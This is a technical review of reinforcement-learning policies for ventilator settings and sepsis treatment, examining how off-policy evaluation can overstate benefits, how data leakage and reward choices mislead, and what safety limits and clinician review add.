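The average covers the records in which a patient in state *s* received action *a*. The reward that followed is r, the next state is s′, and π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there. This update uses the Q-value of π(s′), whereas the earlier learning update used the highest Q-value in the next state. Once the values converge, the estimated return is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first recorded states.

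If the policy would choose a PEEP of 20 for the invented patient at 16:00, the one lucky recovery at that setting inflates the policy's estimated return, just as it inflated the Q-values in training. Evaluating a policy on its own training records therefore repeats the error. Using different patients removes that recovery, but the new records may include nobody in a similar state who received a PEEP of 20, and the fitted model will still produce a value for that setting.

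The method needs a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, including whatever influenced the clinicians' choices. The records must include the actions the policy would take in the states it would reach, and the model must be flexible enough to fit the true values. The method doesn't need an estimate of the behavior policy. Its results vary less than those of importance sampling, but a bad extrapolation is harder to spot than the few enormous weights that reveal an unreliable importance-sampling estimate.

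Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, try to make the estimate readable to clinicians. Their program takes a patient's state, lets the policy choose tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, and looks for recorded patients who were in a similar state and received similar settings. It predicts the patient's next state by averaging theirs, giving closer matches more weight, then repeats the process from the predicted state. Matching also uses a risk score for death within 90 days, calculated at the start of ventilation, so that frail patients are compared with other frail patients.

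The output is a simulated course of treatment that a doctor can review and object to. It shows how much oxygen saturation rises and how often the policy uses aggressive settings. In 10,739 recorded episodes of ventilation, a short decision-tree policy did about as well as a deep-learning policy and better than a program trained to imitate clinicians. But the simulation can run for up to 18 steps, and errors accumulate because each predicted state is the starting point for the next. The formula also returns a prediction even when a patient has no close match, and matching can't account for unrecorded differences between patients.

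### VentAI's score of 83.3

Several later studies borrowed their set-up from VentAI, which Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) describe in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*. Its main database covers patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The developers divided the first 72 hours of ventilation into four-hour steps, summarized each step with 44 measurements, and grouped the results into 650 patient states. Seven levels each of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 gave 343 possible actions. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died in the hospital or within 90 days.

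Peine and colleagues report an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for clinicians. The clinicians' score doesn't match what happened to the patients in the database, 15.8% of whom died within 90 days. Without discounting, a death rate of m gives a return of 100 − 200m, so the observed death rate corresponds to a return of 68.4. A return of 51.1 would mean that 24.4% of patients died, and 83.3 would mean that 8.4% did. The reported returns therefore can't be read as survival rates or converted into death rates in this way.

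Discounting lowers the scores because later rewards count for less. The developers also estimated VentAI's return with weighted importance sampling but the clinicians' return with a learned model. They report that their best model scored 93.6 in validation, 42.6 points above the clinicians' modeled score but only 22.6 above "observable clinician behavior", which puts observed care at about 71. A return of 83.3 is 12 points above observed care, compared with 32 above the modeled score.

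A death rate of 8.4% would also be hard to believe, because it would mean that better ventilator settings prevented nearly half of all deaths. Halving the tidal volume in the ARDS Network trial prevented about a fifth. Peine and colleagues warn against calculating 90-day mortality from VentAI's return. They attribute the size of the effect to constantly adjusting the settings to the patient's whole state, not to the settings alone, and expect a smaller effect in newer records because clinicians now ventilate more gently. They also describe a "reduction in mortality on the test dataset", although VentAI treated none of the patients in that dataset.

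The VentAI paper illustrates the system with two men who died, and each death was scored as a reward of −100. The paper reports rewards of +96 and +98 for the ventilator settings VentAI recommended. These rewards are model predictions, and no record can show that either man would have lived.

Later accounts can overstate such results. Hadweh and colleagues credit VentAI with PEEP levels that improved oxygenation while keeping harmful plateau pressures down. The main VentAI paper reports neither result and lists lung pressures among the data that could be added to the system. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimated hospital death rate lower than the actual one. That is easier to understand than a return, but it is still an estimate for a treatment the patients didn't get, and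 the paper calls for prospective trials.

VentAI also had little training data for the number of state-action pairs it had to learn about. Its 650 states and 343 actions make about 223,000 pairs. The test set, a fifth of the records, holds 36,225 decisions, so the training set, three fifths of the records, should hold roughly 109,000, or about one decision for every two pairs.

Peine and colleagues then built 500 models from different random splits of the data and kept the best. If 500 models were equally good and their estimated returns differed only by chance, the highest would typically lie about three standard deviations above the average. As precautions, the developers chose the model by the lower end of its confidence interval, so a high but uncertain score counted for less, and tested it on separate patients. VentAI also scored 84.1 on a second database with 25,086 episodes of ventilation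 from many American hospitals. This makes it less likely that the result was a fluke of the Boston records, but it wouldn't reveal errors common to both databases. The main paper gives no effective sample size for either database.

Volkers, working with Jim Smit and Jesse Krijthe at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt the approach on a newer version of the Boston database in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*. They used 7,281 patients, eight-hour steps and one setting, driving pressure, at five levels. The best of the first 20 models appeared to beat the clinicians. But across all 40 models, the estimated returns had a standard deviation of 53.1, and nearly half the models showed no improvement.

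The Delft researchers then looked at the weights behind one of the good scores. Of the 1,457 patients in the test set, one carried 46% of the weight and another 25%, which limits the effective sample size to at most 3.7. Without these two patients, the estimate was much less certain and its lower bound fell. The policy and the clinicians had agreed on the best action in only 17% of states, so few patients had received anything like the recommended care throughout.

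To get more reliable estimates, Volkers penalized policies for departing from the clinicians' pattern. The estimates improved, but none of the policies consistently outperformed the clinicians. One version of the penalty directly rewarded a large effective sample size, and it achieved one without bringing the policy any closer to what clinicians did. A reviewer therefore can't accept a high effective sample size on its own, especially if the developers optimized for it.

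These results show how the method behind VentAI can make a policy look better than clinicians when the evidence amounts to two patients. They don't prove that a policy can't outperform clinicians, because the study covered one setting and a policy kept close to existing practice has less room to improve on it.

### VentPilot and the easier patients

VentPilot's main result is easier to understand because it is measured in days. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published the system in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. It learns from records and takes intensive-care doctors' preferences into account. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, discusses the study in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

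The developers used records of 4,296 adults: 3,002 to build the system, 283 to test it in Seoul and 1,011 to test it at the Mayo Clinic. They compared patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations with patients whose care was less close, weighting the groups to make them more comparable. Closer care was associated with 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. The developers also ran a fitted Q-evaluation that favored VentPilot over the clinicians, but its result is in units of their reward. The differences in ventilator-free days come from the weighted comparison.

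Both differences are large for ventilation research. Patients in the ARDS Network trial gained about 2 ventilator-free days from a tidal volume of 6 instead of 12 ml/kg, and the two groups in ACTiVE differed by 0.4 days. VentPilot may be that good, but no clinician in the comparison was following its advice, and there is a simpler possible explanation for such differences.

Suppose 100 patients are easy to ventilate and average 20 ventilator-free days, another 100 are difficult and average 8, and the choice of settings makes no difference to either group. The software recommends ordinary settings. Clinicians choose similar settings for 80 of the easy patients but only 30 of the difficult ones, because the other difficult patients have stiff lungs or falling blood pressure, which lead clinicians to choose unusual settings. The 110 patients whose care resembled the software's advice then average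 16.7 ventilator-free days, and the other 90 average 10.7. Following the advice appears to add 6 ventilator-free days per patient, although it would not help any of them.

Weighting removes this error to the extent that the records show which patients are difficult. With a 12-day gap between easy and difficult patients, the whole 3.1-day Mayo Clinic difference would appear if, after weighting, 63% of the patients in the first group and 37% in the second were easy for reasons nobody recorded. That is a big imbalance to miss after adjusting for severity of illness, so this kind of confounding may explain only part of the difference, though nobody can tell how much from the records alone.

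How the researchers measure resemblance can also bias the comparison. A patient who comes off the ventilator after two days has had 12 four-hourly decisions, while one who needs two weeks has had 84. Complete agreement is far more likely over 12 decisions than over 84, so a strict definition of resemblance would favor patients who recovered quickly. Using the average agreement per decision avoids most of this bias, though extreme averages are still more common in short stays.

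Bihorac makes the general point that records contain the clinician's action and the patient's response but only part of the reasoning in between. The record may not show that a nurse reported the patient was struggling against the ventilator, or that the doctor had planned a scan and wanted the patient stable for the journey. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and impact.

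VentAI's developers also accept that their method must include all the information clinicians used, and they suggest adding lung pressures, heart measurements and images. The second most influential measurement in the current system was prothrombin time, a test of how quickly blood clots. The developers interpret its influence as evidence that VentAI picks up the known association between clotting problems and lung injury. But abnormal clotting is common in very sick patients, whatever is wrong with their lungs, so prothrombin time may only be another marker of illness, like high PEEP.

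### When the record contains the future

A stored record is complete before anyone trains a policy on it, so information from later in a patient's stay can easily end up in an earlier state. The policy then learns and passes its evaluation using facts that no clinician or computer could have had at the time.

Filling in missing values is one way this happens. Not every patient has blood taken every four hours, so researchers copy values into the gaps. Lee and colleagues copied values forward and backward, for up to five consecutive steps. A blood gas result from 04:00 on the invented patient's second day could therefore appear in her record at 08:00 on the first, twenty hours before anyone drew the blood. VentAI's developers mainly carried earlier values forward, which is safer, but they warn that some laboratory values in their records might not be available in time in a real unit.

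Leaks can also come from the choice of patients. VentAI, the Delft study and Lee and colleagues all used only patients who spent at least 24 hours on the ventilator, but a clinician making the first decision can't know which patients those will be. VentAI's developers also excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn within the period studied. They had good reason to, because clinicians reduce support when they expect death, and an algorithm might wrongly learn that less support kills. But in use, the software would have to advise on such patients before anyone had decided to withdraw treatment.

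The least obvious leak comes from dividing time into steps, because a state can then include the patient's response to the treatment it is paired with. Suppose a program summarizes everything between 08:00 and noon as one state and pairs it with the setting used in the same four hours. The invented patient's saturation was 86% at 08:00, her clinicians raised PEEP to 12, and by noon her saturation had reached 93%. If the increase worked within the first hour, her average saturation for the period might be 91%. The program would then learn that clinicians choose a PEEP of 12 at a saturation of 91%, when they chose it at 86%.

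In use, the software would receive a value of 86%, because the improvement hasn't happened yet. In the training records, a four-hour average of 86% would mostly belong to patients who stayed at 86% despite treatment, so what the software learned from them may be wrong for her. An evaluation on other records processed in the same way would contain the same error, and its results could still look excellent.

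The problem also matters for models that recommend drugs and fluids for sepsis (life-threatening organ failure caused by infection), because they usually use four-hour steps too. Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo call it "temporal misalignment" in the title of a 2025 workshop paper, *Off by a beat*. The remedy is to build each state only from information available before the action began, then retrain and retest the policy.

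Shorter steps reduce the damage but don't remove it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), by Sun and Tang, compared step lengths in sepsis records and found that one- and two-hour steps did best overall. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested how policies trained on fixed steps perform when they have to act in real time. It used a simple navigation task and a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the true results can be observed. The policies did significantly worse once they were running, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the drop.

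One cause is that dividing records into regular time steps creates treatment histories that never happened. If a nurse raises PEEP from 8 to 12 halfway through a four-hour step, the average for the step is 10, a setting the patient never received. A second account of the work, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warns that falsely optimistic evaluations could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early. The evidence comes from simulated diabetes, not ventilated patients, so a reviewer can't use it to estimate how much VentAI or VentPilot would lose. But the mechanism would apply to any policy trained on records divided this way.

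### A high score on whose scale?

An off-policy evaluation can be technically sound and still measure the wrong thing, because the developers choose the reward. Different teams' reward formulas give the invented patient's day quite different scores. The IntelliLung formula gave its lowest score to raising PEEP to 16 at noon.

Lee and colleagues give points for gains in oxygen saturation below 95% and subtract a penalty for tidal volumes of at least 10 ml/kg or an FiO2 of at least 60%. The morning decision gets 7 points minus the FiO2 penalty, while both later decisions get no points and the same penalty. The increase that made her blood pressure fall therefore scores the same as the decrease that corrected it. VentAI's reward gives all three decisions zero and adds 100 points later if she survives. Peine and colleagues suggest that a reward for avoiding lung injury might connect settings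 to outcomes more directly.

Some rewards also assume what the evaluation is supposed to test. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an early weaning project by Prasad and colleagues that took its reward from a Pennsylvania hospital's weaning protocol, with a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator. A high return on that reward mostly shows that the policy follows the protocol, which is useful to know but isn't independent evidence that patients do better.

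Simulators have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues check their policy on digital twins, computer models of individual patients. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, simulate patients from similar recorded cases. A simulator can expose dangerous advice before it reaches anyone. But if developers train and evaluate a policy in the same simulator, the policy may score well only because it has learned the simulator's mistakes.

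### What a reviewer should ask to see

In guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2019, Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the algorithm has access to every variable that influenced the clinicians, how much data really supports the result, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients. Developers can easily answer all of these with reassurances, so it is better to request specific files and calculations:

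- The full records of about twenty patients as the software received them, with the time at which each value became available in the hospital. If any value in a state is later than the decision it informed, the developers should fix the data and repeat the whole evaluation.
- The effective sample size for each reported return, the share of weight held by the ten most influential patients, and the result without them. For fitted Q-evaluation, which has no such weights, the equivalent is a count of how often clinicians took the recommended action in similar states.
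- A check of the clinicians' probabilities against what they did. When the model gives an action a 30% chance, clinicians should have chosen it about 30% of the time.
- The clinicians' return, estimated with the same method as the policy's. It should come close to the return calculated from the patients' actual outcomes.
- Scores for every model the team trained, not only the one it selected, and the final score on patients who played no part in the selection.
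- The policy's result under at least one reasonable reward that it wasn't trained on, together with deaths, ventilator-free days and how often it chose extreme settings.

For a comparison like VentPilot's, the reviewer should also ask how the two groups differed before the first ventilator decision. If the patients whose care later resembled the software's advice already had better oxygenation on arrival, the software can't have caused that. The developers should calculate how large an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be to produce the whole result, and ask intensive-care doctors whether one that large is plausible.

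Researchers can also evaluate a random policy. If randomly chosen settings also appear to beat clinicians, the evaluation method is faulty. VentAI's developers calculated the value of a random policy for each model, but the main paper doesn't report the results. Researchers can also test their evaluation method in simulated care, where the true result of every policy is known. *EpiCare* is a public benchmark that does this for five common methods of off-policy evaluation.

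The developers should compare their policy with a simple rule as well as past clinical practice. In VentAI's Boston records, the average tidal volume was 8.3 ml/kg, and the policy chose volumes between 5 and 7.5 ml/kg about three times as often as the clinicians did. Some of its estimated advantage may therefore come from giving smaller breaths, which a hospital can do with a printed protocol. If the policy's estimated results are no better than those of a rule such as "6 ml/kg for everyone, with PEEP from the ARDS Network table", the records provide no reason to expect a hospital to gain anything from the software.

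## Limiting what the policy may recommend

A policy can perform well on average and still make a few dangerous recommendations, so developers also restrict what it may recommend for any one patient. Some restrictions change how the policy learns and others check its output at the bedside, but each prevents only some errors.

### Missing, old and impossible inputs

The first check is on the patient's data. Chang and Kuo discard heart rates outside 30 to 180 beats per minute and fill the gap with the patient's previous value. This removes the zero that a loose electrode produces, but it also removes a true heart rate of 190, so a policy would receive the patient's last in-range rate instead. At the bedside, it would be safer to withhold the recommendation and show staff which reading is out of range.

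Filling in other missing values can also hide problems. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) describe DeepVent, a policy trained on the same Boston database as VentAI. For variables with 30 to 95% of values missing, they carried a patient's last value forward for a limited time, and used the average if the patient had no earlier value. Once filled in, an average pH is indistinguishable from a measured one, even if the patient's blood is severely acidic. The check therefore has to run on the original data, with the time of each measurement.

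Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is not a reliable sign that a patient is stable now, so they give old measurements less weight in the reward. That helps during training, but a hospital would also need to limit how old measurements can be when the policy is in use. For example, it could block PEEP recommendations when there is no recent blood gas result.

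These checks miss values that are plausible but wrong. The saturation reading of 86% from the patient with cold hands was recent and well within any sensible range. The checks also miss anything that nobody records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of insensible fluid loss, such as evaporation from the skin. Without a record of this loss, the software may recommend more fluid for a patient who, as the clinician can see, already has too much.

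### Actions that are rare in the records

The next safeguard removes actions that clinicians seldom or never took. IntelliLung's binned policy can choose only among the 1,870 combinations of settings that occur in its data. However, a combination is allowed even if only one patient received it, and the policy can then recommend it to any patient.

Chang and Kuo make the test depend on the patient. Their program finds the 100 most similar recorded situations and flags an action if clinicians did not take it in any of them. In one example, it flagged a cut in FiO2 from at least 90% to between 35 and 40% while the patient's oxygen saturation was low. But they had 368,169 recorded examples to cover an estimated 50 trillion possible situations, so the program may also flag correct actions that are rare. Neither method excludes mistakes that clinicians made often, so if many of them gave breaths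 that were too large, the policy could still recommend such breaths.

Dividing continuous settings into bins causes a different error. IntelliLung's highest PEEP bin runs from 20 to 50 cmH2O, but a ventilator must be set to a single number. The midpoint would be 35, more than twice the highest PEEP the invented patient received. Converting each setting separately can also produce a combination that no patient received, even if the combination of bins is on the approved list.

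The developers used a model to score how typical a patient's state and settings were of the records, with higher scores for more typical combinations. One of their policies scored −0.38. When they sorted its settings into bins and converted them back, the score fell to −36 using the most common value in each bin, −619 using the average and −2,453 using a random value. A low score means the combination is unfamiliar, which makes its Q-values unreliable. Unfamiliar settings aren't always harmful, though. An FiO2 of 47%, for example, is probably rare only because clinicians prefer round numbers.

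*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, version published in March 2026) avoids the conversion. Its hybrid policies output exact numbers for continuous settings and separately select categorical ones, such as the ventilation mode.

The developers' 2025 experiments show that recommending exact numbers doesn't by itself keep a policy close to the records. HybridIQL, which learns values only from actions that clinicians took, had an estimated return of −6.9, compared with −8.8 for clinicians, and a typicality score of −0.38. HybridEDAC had a much better estimated return of −3.0, but its typicality score was −38, so its recommendations had far less support in the data, about as little as the best of the converted bins. The developers think clinicians are more likely to adopt HybridIQL, and a reviewer should prefer it too.

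### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the Q-values of poorly supported actions during training. For each record, it adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

penalty = α × [log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum covers every possible action in the state, and its logarithm is at least as high as the highest Q-value. The penalty is therefore large when some other action has a much higher Q-value than the one the clinicians chose. Training reduces the penalty by lowering high Q-values in general and raising those of recorded actions. The number α sets the strength of this effect.

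In the invented patient's 16:00 state, the data again include one lucky recovery at a PEEP of 20 (Q-value 7.5), along with, say, 400 patients who went to 12 (Q-value 5.5). If these are the only two actions, and training minimizes half the squared error plus the penalty with α = 0.1, the Q-value for 20 falls to about 3.4 while the value for 12 stays at 5.5, so the one lucky recovery no longer decides the recommendation. If 40 patients had gone to 20, with the same average of 7.5, its Q-value would fall only to about 6.8 and the policy would still recommend it.

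The penalty suppresses a good result seen in only one patient, whether it came from luck or a real benefit. It also doesn't correct for confounding. If clinicians chose a PEEP of 20 for those 40 patients because they looked strong enough to tolerate it, the penalty would not cancel out their good results.

Kondrup and colleagues also settled on α = 0.1. Without the penalty, their policy recommended PEEPs of up to 15 cmH2O. With it, most recommendations were between 0 and 5, as were most of the clinicians' choices in the database. "Conservative" here means close to the records, which doesn't guarantee that the recommended settings are gentle on the lungs. The paper describes DeepVent's recommendations as within safe ranges, but a PEEP of 5 isn't safe for everyone. The invented patient's saturation was 86% at a PEEP of 8, and she improved at 12.

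Yu and colleagues used a simple test for inflated Q-values. The highest possible return was 1, so any estimate above 1 had to be wrong, though estimates below 1 could be wrong too. For unusual patients, an unconstrained policy's estimates rose well above 1, while those of DeepVent and the other constrained policies stayed below it.

### Fixed bounds, and a combination that passes them

A fixed bound rules out a setting however high its Q-value is. Suppose the policy recommends a tidal volume of 10 ml/kg (570 ml) for the invented patient at 08:00, because many patients in old records received such breaths and survived. Her lungs are so stiff that her driving pressure would rise from 14 to 23.5 cmH2O and her plateau pressure to 31.5 cmH2O. A limit of 8 ml/kg, the top of the range in the guidelines, would block the recommendation.

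The software should then recommend the permitted action with the highest Q-value, or make no recommendation. If it only reduced the recommended tidal volume from 10 to 8 ml/kg, the patient's driving pressure would still rise to 19, and the policy may well assign a lower Q-value to 8 ml/kg than to 6.

Suppose that at noon the policy recommends 7.5 ml/kg with a PEEP of 16 cmH2O, and the hospital's limits are 8 ml/kg and 16 cmH2O. Both settings are within the limits. But at that PEEP, a 340 ml breath required a driving pressure of 15 cmH2O, so the recommended breath of about 430 ml would require 19. Added to the PEEP, that would give her a plateau pressure of 35 cmH2O, well above the usual ceiling of 30.

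Catching this takes a joint bound, which predicts the pressure from all the settings together:

predicted plateau pressure = PEEP + tidal volume / compliance

Compliance is the volume the lungs take in per cmH2O of driving pressure. At noon the patient's compliance is 340/12, or about 28 ml per cmH2O, so the formula predicts a plateau pressure of 31 and the joint bound blocks the combination. The bound would allow 6.5 ml/kg with a PEEP of 16, for which the formula predicts 29, but the true pressure would be 32 because the higher PEEP makes her lungs stiffer. The joint bound therefore needs a new measurement soon after each change.

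In pressure-controlled ventilation, peak pressure is roughly PEEP plus the pressure the ventilator adds for each breath. Yu and colleagues use a peak limit of 35 cmH2O. A PEEP of 14 cmH2O with an added pressure of 24 cmH2O gives a peak of about 38 cmH2O, which exceeds that limit even if a hospital would allow either setting alone.

Joint bounds matter especially for policies that value each setting separately. Yousuf and colleagues use *factored* critics to handle six settings. In the binned version, the program learns a value for each bin of each setting and adds these values, so it doesn't need a separate value for every combination. But the sum can't represent harm that occurs only when two settings are high together.

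Bounds also block some correct decisions. A clinician may want a larger breath than the bounds allow for a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and would have to set it manually.

### Limiting each change

Even a setting within bounds can be dangerous if the patient reaches it too quickly. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained policies on data from COVID-19 patients in Dutch intensive care units and limited how much the recommended settings could change at each step. Every hour, the policy chooses a combination of PEEP and FiO2 bins, and for a ventilated patient it may change each by at most one bin.

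This limit prevents sudden jumps, including those caused by a single false reading, but it also prevents jumps that a patient needs. If a tube slips and saturation collapses at an FiO2 of 30%, a clinician may go straight to 100%, but the software can recommend no more than the next bin, 40 to 60%. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians can therefore make better decisions than the restricted policy.

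The limit also doesn't prevent a slow drift, because PEEP can rise from 8 cmH2O to the highest bin (14 and above) in two hourly steps. "One step" is also imprecise, since a move from 6 to almost 14 crosses only one bin boundary. A limit set in cmH2O, with a cap on the total change before someone reassesses the patient, would fix both problems.

### When to recommend nothing

The software can withhold a recommendation when it is too uncertain. Yu and colleagues calculate an uncertainty score for each patient from the variance of a learned output across recent time steps. A high score strengthens the conservative penalty during training and can serve as a warning during use. However, a patient whose condition is changing fast could score high even if the records contain many similar patients, and a stable patient unlike anyone in the records could score low. Hospitals would need to check that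 recommendations with high scores are worse before relying on the warning.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2025) uses conformal methods to add a measure of confidence. These methods generally use held-out cases to set a threshold so that the predicted set contains the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee is an average over patients like those in the held-out cases, so it can fail in a hospital with sicker patients. Ventilation poses a further difficulty because the records don't contain the right answer.

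Silence also makes sense when the policy has little to add. Roggeveen and colleagues propose a measure for this, called *delta-Q*:

delta-Q = Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, clinician's action)

A delta-Q near zero means the model gives the two decisions about the same value. The researchers suggest that a sudden change in delta-Q could prompt a clinician to reassess the patient. But a large delta-Q may come from a bad estimate. In the invented patient's 16:00 state, before any conservative penalty, a PEEP of 20 has a delta-Q of 2.0 over a PEEP of 12, entirely because of one lucky recovery. An alert should therefore also show how many similar patients received the recommended action.

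Uncertainty measures don't detect confounding, so the software can still be very confident and wrong about high PEEP.

### Building safety into the reward

Developers can also change the reward to make a policy less likely to recommend unsafe actions. IntelliLung's reward combines ventilator-free days with points for keeping measurements in a safe range. When the developers gave credit for ventilator-free days only at the end of an episode, weighting those days heavily made the range points irrelevant. With a small weight, early decisions received almost no credit for the outcome unless the discount factor γ was very close to 1, and a γ that high makes Q-values less stable. The developers therefore spread the credit over every step.

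With that reward, the average Q-value over a patient's time on the ventilator correlated with the range points at 0.37. When the reward combined range points with a large reward for survival or a large penalty for death, the correlation was only 0.04, so the range points had almost no influence. Yousuf and colleagues chose the reward by multi-objective optimization, which looks for the best compromise between several goals.

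Rewarding a policy for keeping a measurement in range can also produce the wrong behavior. Xu and colleagues warn that a point for keeping blood pressure between 70 and 80 may encourage actions that directly raise blood pressure, whether or not the patient recovers. They instead reward improvement in the patient's overall state and penalize more intensive treatment. A large language model writes candidate formulas for this reward, and the researchers select one based on how well it tracks outcomes in the records.

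Kondrup and colleagues base a reward on the change in a severity score, where higher means sicker. Their printed formula subtracts the earlier score from the later one, so taken literally it would reward deterioration. This may be only a misprint, but a reviewer should run the reward code on data from a patient who is getting worse to check that it doesn't reward the decline.

Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much the reward weights matter. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions and derived two policies from each, one with the limit on changes and one without. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well under the weights used to train them. The researchers then scored these again with five other weightings of short-term and final rewards, a method they call *cross off-policy evaluation*, and 44% failed. All the scores came from one Dutch database, so they don't show that a policy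 would work in another country. One model with good scores was biased against a particular combination of high PEEP and high FiO2, which the researchers thought could rule it out for clinical use.

### Counting hazards in the AI Clinician

A safety review can also start from specific mistakes that clinicians want to prevent. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning policy for sepsis, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the policy's developers trained it on data from 17,083 patients. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

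The reviewers used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Hazardous action | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 |
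| Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 liters of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 |

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians took a hazardous action 21,489 times and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action in the training data and retrained the policy. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 hazardous actions, 12% fewer than the clinicians took but only 6% fewer than the original policy recommended.

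The retrained policy's estimated return fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Some of that drop is automatic because the new score includes the penalties. The reviewers conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance, but many hazards remained, and that result is more important. A penalty lowers an action's score but does not forbid it. The penalties probably had so little effect partly because each of the 750 states groups patients with somewhat different blood pressures, and the policy gives them all the same dose.

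A fixed rule at the bedside would have blocked all 18,929, because the definitions use only recorded measurements. It would also have blocked some good decisions. For example, patients with a certain kind of brain hemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure, and clinicians may choose not to treat low blood pressure in someone who is dying. For hazards with such exceptions, the software could withhold its recommendation and let the clinician decide.

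The count doesn't show how many patients would be harmed, because the reviewers didn't compare outcomes after hazardous decisions with outcomes after other decisions. It also covers only four hazards, and the reviewers name others that a finished system should include, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure or ARDS. A ventilator team could write a similar list, starting with raising PEEP when blood pressure is already low.

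### Trying the policy on digital twins

A simulator can estimate how a patient would respond to settings that nobody used. Yu and colleagues trained a policy called T-CQL on 11,585 patients and then let it control ventilation in 98 digital twins. T-CQL combines conservative Q-learning with a transformer, a neural network that here reads a series of past states instead of only the latest one. The twins use equations for how gas and blood move through the lungs and body, with starting conditions calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital.

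The researchers counted how often a policy kept arterial oxygen at 60 mmHg or above, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or below and peak pressure at 35 cmH2O or below.

| Policy | Off-policy score from records | All three limits met in the twins | Driving pressure reduced in the twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

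DeepVent's off-policy score on patient records was far better than clinicians', but it did worse than clinicians in simulations with digital twins. Either the off-policy score or the simulator is misleading, and a hospital would want to know which before using the policy. Yu and colleagues think it is the off-policy score.

T-CQL did best on every measure, but its lead over clinicians in the twins is small. It met all three limits in 47 of the 98 twins (48.0%), fewer than half, while clinicians met them in 43 (43.9%). That difference could easily be chance. A joint bound could enforce the pressure limit directly, though it might make the oxygen and carbon dioxide limits harder to meet.

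T-CQL learned from patient records, not the digital twins, so it can't have succeeded merely by exploiting the simulator's errors. But the test covered only what the simulator's equations include. It measured pressures and blood gases, not lung injury or survival, and it didn't include cold fingers that distort oxygen readings, slipped tubes, or patients who struggle against the ventilator.

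## Designing the clinician's review of each recommendation

In an advisory or confirm-to-apply system, the clinician has to catch errors that the software's own limits miss, such as an oxygen reading distorted by a cold finger. Some clinicians are in a position to do this, but for others approval is a formality in which they tap a screen and the hospital records that a human agreed.

### What a reviewer needs

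Clinician approval is most useful when the clinician has information that the software lacks. A doctor at the bedside can feel that the hypothetical patient's hands are cold, but a doctor at a workstation has only the same 86% reading as the software and will probably agree with its advice, however skilled they are.

The missing information may be about what the patient wants. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski (who led the development of the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy), Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that current models can't distinguish sepsis that treatment could reverse from sepsis at the natural end of a life. They want such systems to consider advance directives and stated preferences. Until a ventilator policy does, it could keep recommending ways to gain ventilator-free days for a patient whose request for comfort care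 is known only to the staff.

Checking recommendations also takes time. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical-care physicians chose treatments for written cases, taking a median of 106 seconds per case. At that pace, a doctor covering 12 ventilated patients for a 12-hour night would spend 64 minutes on reviews if each patient had a recommendation every four hours. Hourly recommendations would take more than four hours, not counting time spent walking to beds. A hospital can reduce the load by showing a recommendation only when it differs meaningfully from the current settings.

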